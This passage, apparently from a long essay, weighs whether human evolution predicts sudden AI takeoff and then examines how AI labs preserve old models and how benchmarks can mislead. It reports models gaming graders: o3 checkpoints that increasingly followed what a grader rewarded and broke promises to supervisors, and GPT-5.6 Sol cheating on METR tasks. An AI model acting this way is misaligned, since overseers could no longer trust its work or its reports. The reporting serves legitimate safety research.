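The gain in the fourth step could be in ability or in effect on the world. AI Impacts allows for both when it describes evolution as having produced discontinuous progress "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". The extinct relatives of modern humans are evidence against the first reading and slight evidence for the second.

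| Claim | What the extinct relatives do to it |
| --- | --- |
| The split was recent | Leave it intact; the Neanderthal split was more recent still |
| The brains are alike in design | Leave it mostly intact; fossils record volume and shape but not wiring |
| The achievements differ enormously | Leave it intact; no extinct relative is known to have farmed or smelted metal |
| A small change in design caused a leap in ability | Weaken it; brain size, toolmaking and the use of fire all passed through intermediate stages |
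| A small change in ability caused a leap in effect | Strengthen it a little; Neanderthals had large brains and good tools but stayed rare |
| AI development resembles evolution | Leave it intact; fossils have no bearing on it |

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If ability itself can increase suddenly, developers could test an AI system one month, find nothing alarming, and be overtaken by its successor the next. If only its effects come suddenly, the economy would hardly change for years while tests showed steady improvement, and then it would change fast.

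### Returns on bigger and better brains

Yudkowsky (2013) made the most detailed case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and he looked to hominin evolution for evidence.

He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks size was the smaller part of the change. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, humans should have evolved much sooner, so most of the improvement was probably in how the brain processes information.

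Du and colleagues' estimate for constant selection showed that brains could have grown faster than they did. But another possible explanation for the slow pace is that a bigger brain's advantages outweighed its disadvantages only some of the time. In that case, even a simple increase in size would have taken millions of years, so the time it took is weak evidence about what changed inside the brain.

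Yudkowsky next uses an idea from economics. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent instead of 20. If extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew, so he infers that better design made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before. Similarly, better AI software could make it worthwhile to run it on far more computers.

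This assumes that improvements in design came first. Meat and cooking may also have made energy easier to get, so that hominins could support larger brains of the old design. The small-brained species are hard to reconcile with the argument too. The ancestors of *Homo floresiensis* presumably had much the same brain design as other early *Homo*, yet the lineage either kept an ape-sized brain or went back to one.

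Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence did not get harder to improve as it increased. In his example, evolution took 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to go from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. He admits that these three markers are arbitrary, but the longer series of skulls supports his argument, since brains kept growing until near the end of the last ice age.

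Steady returns alone do not produce a sudden takeoff, so Yudkowsky adds feedback. Natural selection shaped hominin brains from outside, and getting smarter did not let hominins redesign their own neurons. An AI system that could improve its own design would get better at doing so as it became more intelligent. If an outside process adds one unit of intelligence a year, growth is linear. If the yearly gain is instead a fixed share of existing intelligence, growth is exponential, and it can be faster still if each round of improvement also takes less time. The fossils support the claim that intelligence could increase through gradual steps, but the feedback is an assumption about AI.

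One of Yudkowsky's supporting points depends directly on the extinctions. He writes that if intelligence had become harder and harder to improve, other species would have had time to catch up, so the leading species should have near rivals. He compares this with poison, which millions of species use and none monopolises. He takes the absence of near rivals to humans as evidence that returns did not diminish. But humans had near rivals until recently, including the large-brained Neanderthals and Denisovans. An observer 65,000 years ago would have seen the near rivals that Yudkowsky says diminishing returns would produce. His argument still works for chimpanzees, which survived and never developed even a simple language, though perhaps only because language would have been of little use to them.

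It is also easy to read too much into the fact that humans evolved at all, since only a species that succeeded can ask how hard it was. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, every one of which takes ten hours or more on average. The lucky few who finish will have spent about an hour on each lock, so their times don't show which locks were hardest. A hard step should therefore take up a large share of the time available. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short for that, so Yudkowsky concludes that this last stretch of evolution was about as easy as it looks.

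### The *Homo erectus* reactor test

*Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument for a general audience. It notes that chimpanzees don't write at all, not even mediocre scientific papers. It argues that the human line crossed a threshold at some point after it split from the chimpanzee line, and that the result looked like a dam breaking. It challenges doubters to produce evidence that *Homo erectus* tried to build nuclear reactors two million years ago but was very bad at it.

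*Homo sapiens* would have failed this test for almost all of its history. People built the first reactor in 1942, about 300,000 years after the species appeared, and nobody attributes this to a recent improvement in their brains. Iron smelting and writing, the page's other examples, are only a few thousand years old. A threshold defined by such achievements falls within the history of a single species, and most members of that species lived below it, as *Homo erectus* did.

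*Homo erectus* used the technology of its own time, but badly. It made cruder handaxes than later ones, and it may have used fire long before anyone could light one. Stone tools are a fairer test than reactors of whether extinct hominins had weaker versions of human skills, and they show that these hominins did.

The page's claim that "human-level intelligence" is a useful phrase is better supported. Something about people makes a technological civilisation possible, and living chimpanzees lack it. This would be true whether the ability evolved in one step or many.

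### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this argument in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued for a more gradual forecast in a 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky began by commenting on it passage by passage. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world.

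Yudkowsky accepted the first half and rejected the second. He replied that chimpanzees have at least "95% of the brain tech" but not "10% of the environmental impact". No ape, he argued, drives a car with ten times a human's accident rate or has travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He added that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly at a slightly lower speed. When Christiano's essay said that a slightly worse AI would come before a really powerful one, Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced "a slightly worse human", *Homo erectus*, before humans.

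This is the strongest form of the argument because it takes an extinct relative into account. *Homo erectus* shows that an intermediate between apes and humans can exist for well over a million years without having an intermediate effect. But using it this way also means accepting that the intermediate existed, and anyone able to test *Homo erectus* would have found it well ahead of a chimpanzee.

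Yudkowsky's other favourite comparison is with a nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies away if k is 0.999 and grows if k is 1.001, so a tiny change in design makes an enormous difference to the outcome. Yudkowsky cites figures for the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942. With k at 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

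The reactor ran that slowly because a small share of its neutrons emerge only after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the other neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth continues once the threshold is crossed, at a speed that depends on the length of each cycle. Henrich's model of cultural learning also has a threshold and a cycle, which is a human generation, so a population could cross the threshold and notice nothing for thousands of years. An AI system that improved itself might have a cycle of months or minutes, and the evidence from hominins doesn't indicate which.

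In a later session, Christiano asked why a self-contained society of AI systems would make almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly a great deal. Yudkowsky said this sounded like asking for a forecast of global warming based on the impact of *Homo erectus*. Christiano replied that AI is different because people can measure it as it improves. They can time a system on a task and grade the result, and one of the tasks can be AI research without human help. However he looked at it, he expected performance on that task to rise continuously.

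This reply answers only one of the two versions of the argument. The evidence of *Homo erectus*'s ability is indirect, because nobody was there to test it. Developers can test each AI system directly, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether ability is rising smoothly. But they could not tell from smoothly rising test scores how much economic or military effect the next few points will have, and Yudkowsky's comparison was about that effect.

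### When culture overtook evolution

Christiano also argued from hominins that culture should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, and that AI should overtake human researchers in the same way. By the time AI-driven progress was ten times faster than human-driven progress, he reasoned, it would already have taken over. Yudkowsky responded by asking exactly when hominin intelligence had been as fast as evolution.

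Stone tools allow a rough comparison of technological and biological change. In Paige and Perreault's counts, the number of steps in the longest toolmaking sequences grew by about three quarters between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, not much faster than brain volume. After that, it more than doubled, while brain volume grew by much less. Toolmaking steps and brain volume are different kinds of quantity, and there are few early sites, but hominins' techniques do seem to have changed not much faster than their bodies for a very long time. That fits Christiano's picture of a crossover better than it fits a sudden takeover.

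He expected progress to be fast. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, he thought, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole series would be over within a year. The two men also agreed that an AI needing two years to complete its takeoff would come before one needing only two hours. They disagreed about whether the gap between them would be more than two years, which would give the slower AI time to finish first.

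Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much brain size explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano thought the difference came mostly from size, or from changes that go along with size. He extrapolated from the link between brain size and intelligence among people, and put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison, because people who score that low have usually suffered some damage and are not simply scaled-down humans. He also pointed to elephants, whose brains are three to four times as heavy as a human's. Christiano answered that elephants need large brains to run large bodies.

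Neanderthals had brains as large as those of modern humans but never came near modern humans' later effect on the world, so brain size cannot explain that effect. A new brain design is also a doubtful explanation. Yudkowsky himself described the last part of the human jump as the point when hominins began to increase their own food supply. They did that by farming, and farming began with no sign of a new design.

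### Turning evolutionary time into AI time

Yudkowsky sometimes uses the timing of human evolution to forecast AI progress. In his 2013 report, he imagines that engineers need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would then be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and very little time to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. In the 2021 exchange, he observed that people had gone from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being able to build simple AI within 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution. He concluded that AI will go from mediocre to great self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour.

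A reader later worked out a version of this calculation for *Homo erectus*, and Yudkowsky called it a good imitation of his own reasoning. The reader divided the time since *Homo erectus* appeared by the time since life began, then multiplied by the age of AI research, which had started 65 years earlier:

2 million ÷ 3.77 billion × 65 years = 0.0345 years.

An AI at the level of *Homo erectus* would thus arrive less than two weeks before one at the human level. (The reader gave the answer as a little under twelve days, but it comes to 12.6.)

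Nothing in the argument requires the clock to start with the first cells. It concerns the difference between humans and chimpanzees, so the split between them is at least as natural a starting point. Nor does AI have to start in the 1950s. Nearly all of today's leading systems descend from the deep learning methods that took over the field after 2012, 14 years ago. With both changes, the formula becomes

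2 million ÷ 6.5 million × 14 years = 4.3 years.

The table gives the result for four starting points in evolution and two in AI.

| Start of the evolutionary clock | Years ago | With 65 years of AI research | With 14 years of deep learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First life | 3.77 billion | 12.6 days | 2.7 days |
| First great diversity of animals | 550 million | 86 days | 19 days |
| First primates | 66 million | 2 years | 5 months |
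| Split from chimpanzees | 6.5 million | 20 years | 4.3 years |

The answers range from less than three days to 20 years, depending on the starting point. Yudkowsky's two figures, a month and an hour, also require different starting points. Scaled to 65 years of AI research, 10,000 years of human history becomes a month if evolution is counted from 7.8 million years ago. It becomes an hour if the count starts 5.7 billion years ago, before the Earth existed.

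Years are also a poor measure of effort in AI because spending and computing power have grown so much. If the effort put into deep learning had doubled every year, half of all the effort so far would have come in the past year. The most recent 31 percent, which corresponds to 4.3 years in the table, would have come in a little over six months. The calculation depends on the choice of clock and unit of effort, and nobody has given a reason to prefer one choice over the others.

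The formula also assumes that AI passes through the same levels as hominins, in the same order. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it might not, since chess programs beat every human player without going through a stage comparable to *Homo erectus*.

### Christiano's reply about selection

Christiano's main answer to the hominid variation argument is that evolution did not select for technology. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave more descendants, and for most of history a talent for engineering did not help. Selection can smoothly improve what it targets while something else changes abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

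Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the idea with a student who spends years on physics and then learns abstract algebra unusually fast. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a leap, but only because the student had been working on something else. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would have made steadier progress.

AI Impacts argues that if evolution had been selecting for human-like success, it could have made creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. *Homo floresiensis*, which had an ape-sized brain and used stone tools, comes close to that description. This gives the reply some support, although it also shows how little such a creature might affect its surroundings.

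Christiano added that there is a limit to how strongly the human leap can support the view that intelligence naturally improves in jumps. Let p be the chance that evolution would have produced such a leap for reasons specific to evolution, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap is then at most 1/p times as likely if progress is naturally jumpy as if it is smooth, so observing it can multiply the odds of jumpiness by at most 1/p. Someone who initially gives jumpiness a 20 percent chance and sets p at one half should end up no higher than 33 percent. If p is one tenth, the limit is 71 percent.

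So a great deal depends on p, which Yudkowsky thought Christiano had set too high. He called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance that explains away the only known case and then goes back to assuming smooth progress. He argued that a small change to an apelike brain opened up a huge range of new skills, whatever evolution was selecting for, so such changes exist and AI researchers could come across one too.

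The evidence on hominins favours Christiano's view of the past. Human numbers and energy use grew mostly after brains had stopped growing, so bigger brains can hardly have been selected for producing that growth. Yudkowsky weakens his answer by calling the change small. Some three million years of changes to brains, hands, childhood and social life separate australopiths from modern humans, and at least some of those changes came one after another. But his basic point holds, because a long series of modest changes did lead to spaceflight, and nobody looking at the early ones would have predicted it.

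The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in 2020 and was only partly persuaded. He asked why chimpanzees have so little culture, and offered three explanations with rough probabilities:

- Culture is of little use until an animal has other skills (40 percent). Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the number of times it will be passed on before somebody gets it wrong, from 10 to 20 on average. The value of culture could therefore rise steeply without any oversight on evolution's part.
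- Culture would have been useful, but evolution had trouble selecting for it (45 percent). Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains nothing.
- Culture requires complicated mental machinery that takes a long time to evolve (15 percent).

Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano. Ngo then questioned whether people would do much better than evolution. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique in 1969. They also choose a training task and let an automatic process adjust the system until it does the task well, instead of designing modern systems in detail. If they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope for general ability to follow, general ability is a side effect for them, as technology was for evolution.

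Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful improvements to their AI systems. If Christiano's reply depended on both claims, and the two were independent, it would have a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff, because he thought the reasoning was too uncertain to rely on heavily.

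Shah objected that the reply does not need the second condition. Developers can miss many improvements and still make steady progress, as long as they keep the systems that work better. That seems right for any skill that developers test and customers pay for. Ngo's worry applies to skills that nobody tests, which is a narrower but real problem.

### Pope on stored-up learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, explains the human leap differently in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* ("Sharp left turn" is a term in AI safety for a sudden, broad rise in ability.) Every animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies. Only genes reach the next generation, and they change very slowly. Human culture let people also pass on some of what they had learned.

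Pope estimates how much learning is wasted. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, culture should advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. In his view, the leap came when humans began to keep learning that had previously been lost, while individual brains went on improving smoothly. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large system, so they cannot suddenly become a billion times more efficient by no longer discarding the results.

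The evidence from extinct hominins supports the argument's explanation but not the speed it claims. If culture were 100,000 times as fast as evolution, ten years of it would achieve as much as a million years of natural selection. Yet if Paige and Perreault are right, hominins have had cumulative culture for about 600,000 years, and for most of that time, before progress sped up, it gave them only slightly more elaborate stone tools. During that slow period, either they kept far less than a ten-thousandth of what they learned, or most of what they kept was knowledge of local plants, animals and neighbours that never built up into new technology.

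Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered arguments of this kind in 2025. He pointed out that people not only passed knowledge on but also discovered it, with nobody to copy from, and kept adding to it for thousands of years. Language models got most of their knowledge from text that people had already written. An AI system that could keep making discoveries and building on them without human help would be doing what humans did, and its progress might look quite different from that of earlier systems. This is a fair objection to using the smooth progress of past models as a guide to the future. But because it rests on a claim about how such a system would learn, it does not restore the analogy with evolution.

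Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He says one could happen if AI systems took over AI research, or if they sought out new training data for themselves much faster than people do science. He expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture did, and he thinks researchers could study both in advance on existing systems. He objects to treating human evolution as evidence for either route.

### Whether the step into culture can happen again

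The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people mistake a collective achievement for an individual one. No single human could build a rocket, or even a pencil, without knowledge from earlier generations. In his view, humans differ from chimpanzees mainly because humans began to accumulate knowledge, which a species can begin to do only once. AI systems enter a world where this has already happened, so they cannot repeat the gain by being somewhat cleverer than the people around them.

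Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He agrees that the human advantage has several causes, including larger numbers, language and better brains, and that the more one of them explains, the less is left for the others to explain. He even gives an example that supports the objection. Suppose a society's achievements depend on how much of their thinking its members can pool. Going from none to 1 percent might multiply those achievements far more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent.

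He doubts that this describes the real world, and his best reason is the printing press. If nearly all the benefit came from crossing the first threshold, printing should have added little to speech and writing, yet the Industrial Revolution followed it. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, because people still forget, misunderstand one another and take 20 years to educate. A thousand copies of Einstein who could read each other's minds would have a large advantage over a thousand ordinary physicists.

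The long record of population and energy use supports his view. Growth sped up with farming and again with industry, both long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge. That first step may have been unrepeatable, but others followed it. Vinding's point still greatly weakens the original comparison. If most of the gap between chimpanzee and rocket engineer came from pooled knowledge, the gap is a poor measure of what a slightly better brain, or a slightly better AI system, can do by itself.

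AI began past the human threshold in one respect, its ability to copy what it has learned. In Henrich's model, small populations lose skills because every learner copies imperfectly. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which a computer can copy exactly, so even a single system can keep everything it has learned. Moving knowledge between two differently built systems is harder. Yudkowsky thought it might be easier for one AI to relearn a lesson from the original data than to copy it from another.

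## What records AI development keeps of its weaker systems

AI's weaker systems need not disappear as completely as *Homo erectus* did. A developer that stores a model's weights can run the same system again later, including on tests that nobody had thought of when the model was trained. A company that kept every version of every model would have the equivalent of a living *Homo erectus*, along with its ancestors and cousins.

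As far as outsiders know, no company keeps that much, and the public can run only a small part of what survives. Someone looking back in fifty years might find weights in company storage, published weights, some copies saved partway through training, and many papers and dated test scores.

### Weights in storage

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised that for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including that researchers still have a lot to learn from past models. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and stores the answers. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An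 update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He also noted that the promise's main weakness is that it ends if the company does, and suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

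Storing a model is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, so companies retire the old ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows how quickly this happens. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and retired it in June 2026. By early December 2026, the oldest Claude model still running on Anthropic's own platforms was Haiku 4.5, less than 14 months old. Some cloud companies that host Claude set their own retirement dates. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement leaves researchers without access to models for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

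OpenAI's models have similar lifespans. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2026, according to the company's release notes. On 11 December 2026, it will also remove o3 and GPT-5 from the service through which programmers use its models. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access, according to OpenAI's list of retirements, but the list contains no promise to preserve weights. The company evidently keeps some weights, since researchers have recently tested early versions of o3.

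### Published weights and checkpoints

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot fully retire it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. The table lists some of these open-weight models with their scores on the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

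| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best score of any earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 114 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 140 | 143 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 141 | 148 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 155 |

Open models have usually been somewhat behind the best closed models, but they catch up with older closed models. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4's score 16 months after GPT-4 came out, and Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score nine months after o3 came out. A future researcher who wants a system about as capable as o3 will therefore be able to find one, but it won't be o3 itself and may differ from it in other ways.

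Weights also reveal little about how a developer produced them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Fortune (2025) noted that the company was still withholding the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

Checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training, are the closest thing to a record of a model's growth. Developers make them routinely, partly so that a crash does not ruin a long run, but seldom publish them. One exception is Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. Researchers can look up which text each model had been trained on by each checkpoint. Even the largest Pythia model was far weaker than the leading systems of its day. A post on the personal blog vale.rocks argues that most developers have little interest in preserving every step, and often do not keep even the final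 product for long.

### Four stages of one training run

The best example of what checkpoints can reveal is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of o3 by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. They examined four checkpoints from a single run of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else.

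Ordinary test results cannot answer this, because the two motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The team therefore gave the model false beliefs. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

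(share of the first copy's programs with double quotes) − (share of the second copy's programs with double quotes).

A large positive result means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the users. The researchers repeated this for three choices of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law as a control. That took 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint.

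The preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. This time, the invented documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

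| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Testing only the late checkpoint would have revealed the tendency but not that it had grown during training. The team was also using older systems to study a new question. OpenAI had released o3 more than a year earlier, and a 2025 study of a different problem had already included the first and last of the four checkpoints.

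The method has passed some tests. Another group had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks, and on one style choice its average preference for the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short tasks. Retraining a checkpoint on invented documents may also alter more than the intended belief. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Four checkpoints are also too few to show whether the change between one and the next was smooth.

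Outsiders cannot repeat the study, because OpenAI has not published the checkpoints. The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recommends that developers audit checkpoints during training.

For most checkpoints, the only public record is a written description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, for example, describes snapshots from early in training that speculated about what a grader would check. Such reports are useful, but they cover only what their writers thought to examine. The original Peking Man fossils, a collection of *Homo erectus* bones that disappeared in 1941, are similarly known from casts and descriptions.

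### How test scores can mislead

A dated test score is the most common record of an old model and the easiest to misread. When most models score close to 0 or 100 percent on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. They call a test saturated once the best models score near the top, and usually replace it with a harder one.

When a test is replaced, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Anyone who compared the two scores without noticing that the test had changed would think that AI had become much worse at hacking.

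Revising a test can also change how large an improvement seems. On one version of a general index by the company Artificial Analysis, noze reports scores of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a revised version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a six-point gain between the same models.

Running every old model on every new test would solve the problem, but it takes time and money, and outsiders can't do it once a company retires the model. On the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives no score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when it came out in November 2025.

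All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, based on tasks where small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit. If errors are independent, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

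| Chance of getting each symbol right | Score on the test |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model that improves from 50 to 70 percent accuracy on each symbol of an answer seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 80 to 95 percent seems to have made a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the apparent jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

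Some jumps survived this criticism. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and his colleagues at Tsinghua University tested saved versions of language models from throughout training. On certain tasks the models did no better than chance until their errors in predicting text fell below a particular level, and then began to improve, even under scoring that gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring may also suit some purposes, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run. But it measures when a system becomes useful, which can be much later than when it starts to improve. Testing the ability of *Homo erectus* by whether it built nuclear reactors would likewise miss every ability short of that.

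### Two scales for systems of different strength

To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, researchers need a scale on which neither is too weak or too strong to measure. The research nonprofit METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

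The figure refers to human working time, and the models usually finish much faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, and puts the doubling time at about 129 days. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

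METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Its January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and people who know a project well would do them faster than METR's testers did.

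Cheating has become another difficulty. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of about 24, which would represent more than a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 129 days.

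METR's record also has gaps. As of May 2026 it included no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers far more systems, because it uses results from many existing tests. It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the test is

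1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A statistical fit finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy test and model B scores 90 percent. On a hard test, B scores 10 percent and model C scores 50 percent. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is 2.2 units above A, and C is 2.2 units above B. C is therefore 4.4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test. This comparison works only because B took both tests, and psychologists who compare chimpanzees with people have no living species in between to test.

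The index and METR's time horizon broadly agree. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would be one doubling every 130 days at five points per doubling. This agreement is only a check on consistency, because Epoch AI derived the conversion by comparing the two scales.

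The index has the same faults as the tests it is based on. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, or report only the flattering results, though Epoch AI also runs its own tests. A model that is excellent in one narrow field may get a low score. Adding new models and tests also changes the scores of older models. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026 and 155 by December, although the model had not changed.

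### Whether measured progress looks continuous

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base part of Google DeepMind's safety plans on approximate continuity, the assumption that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this is right, developers can test safety methods on each generation of systems and find the flaws before the next one. The methods need to work only on the systems that the next few increases in scale might produce, not on arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues write that progress does not look discontinuous enough for a jump straight from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, which would very likely bring some serious problem that nobody had foreseen.

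They set no limit on how fast ability may grow in calendar time, because AI that does research could speed up the inputs. A rise over a few weeks would count as continuous if years' worth of computing and research had gone into it.

Epoch AI's index mostly supports them. Its largest jump came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before them, the best score was rising by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored about 8 points above that trend, which put it roughly 16 months ahead. From then until the summer of 2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year, and no single release raised it by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at that rate.

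Even that break may have been less sharp than it looks. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out. Progress on METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Reasoning models also came with a large new input, since developers were putting much more effort into reinforcement learning.

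The best score had reached 173 by December 2026. The September trend predicted 168.8, so the leading model was about four months ahead. Measured against the prediction for early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the lead would be less than seven months. Recalculated scores account for some of the difference. All these dates are release dates, and developers often have stronger unreleased models.

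Scores on single tests can rise much faster. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. The last column below gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, to allow for the flattening of the S-shaped curve near 0 and 100 percent. Højmark and colleagues used log-odds for the same reason.

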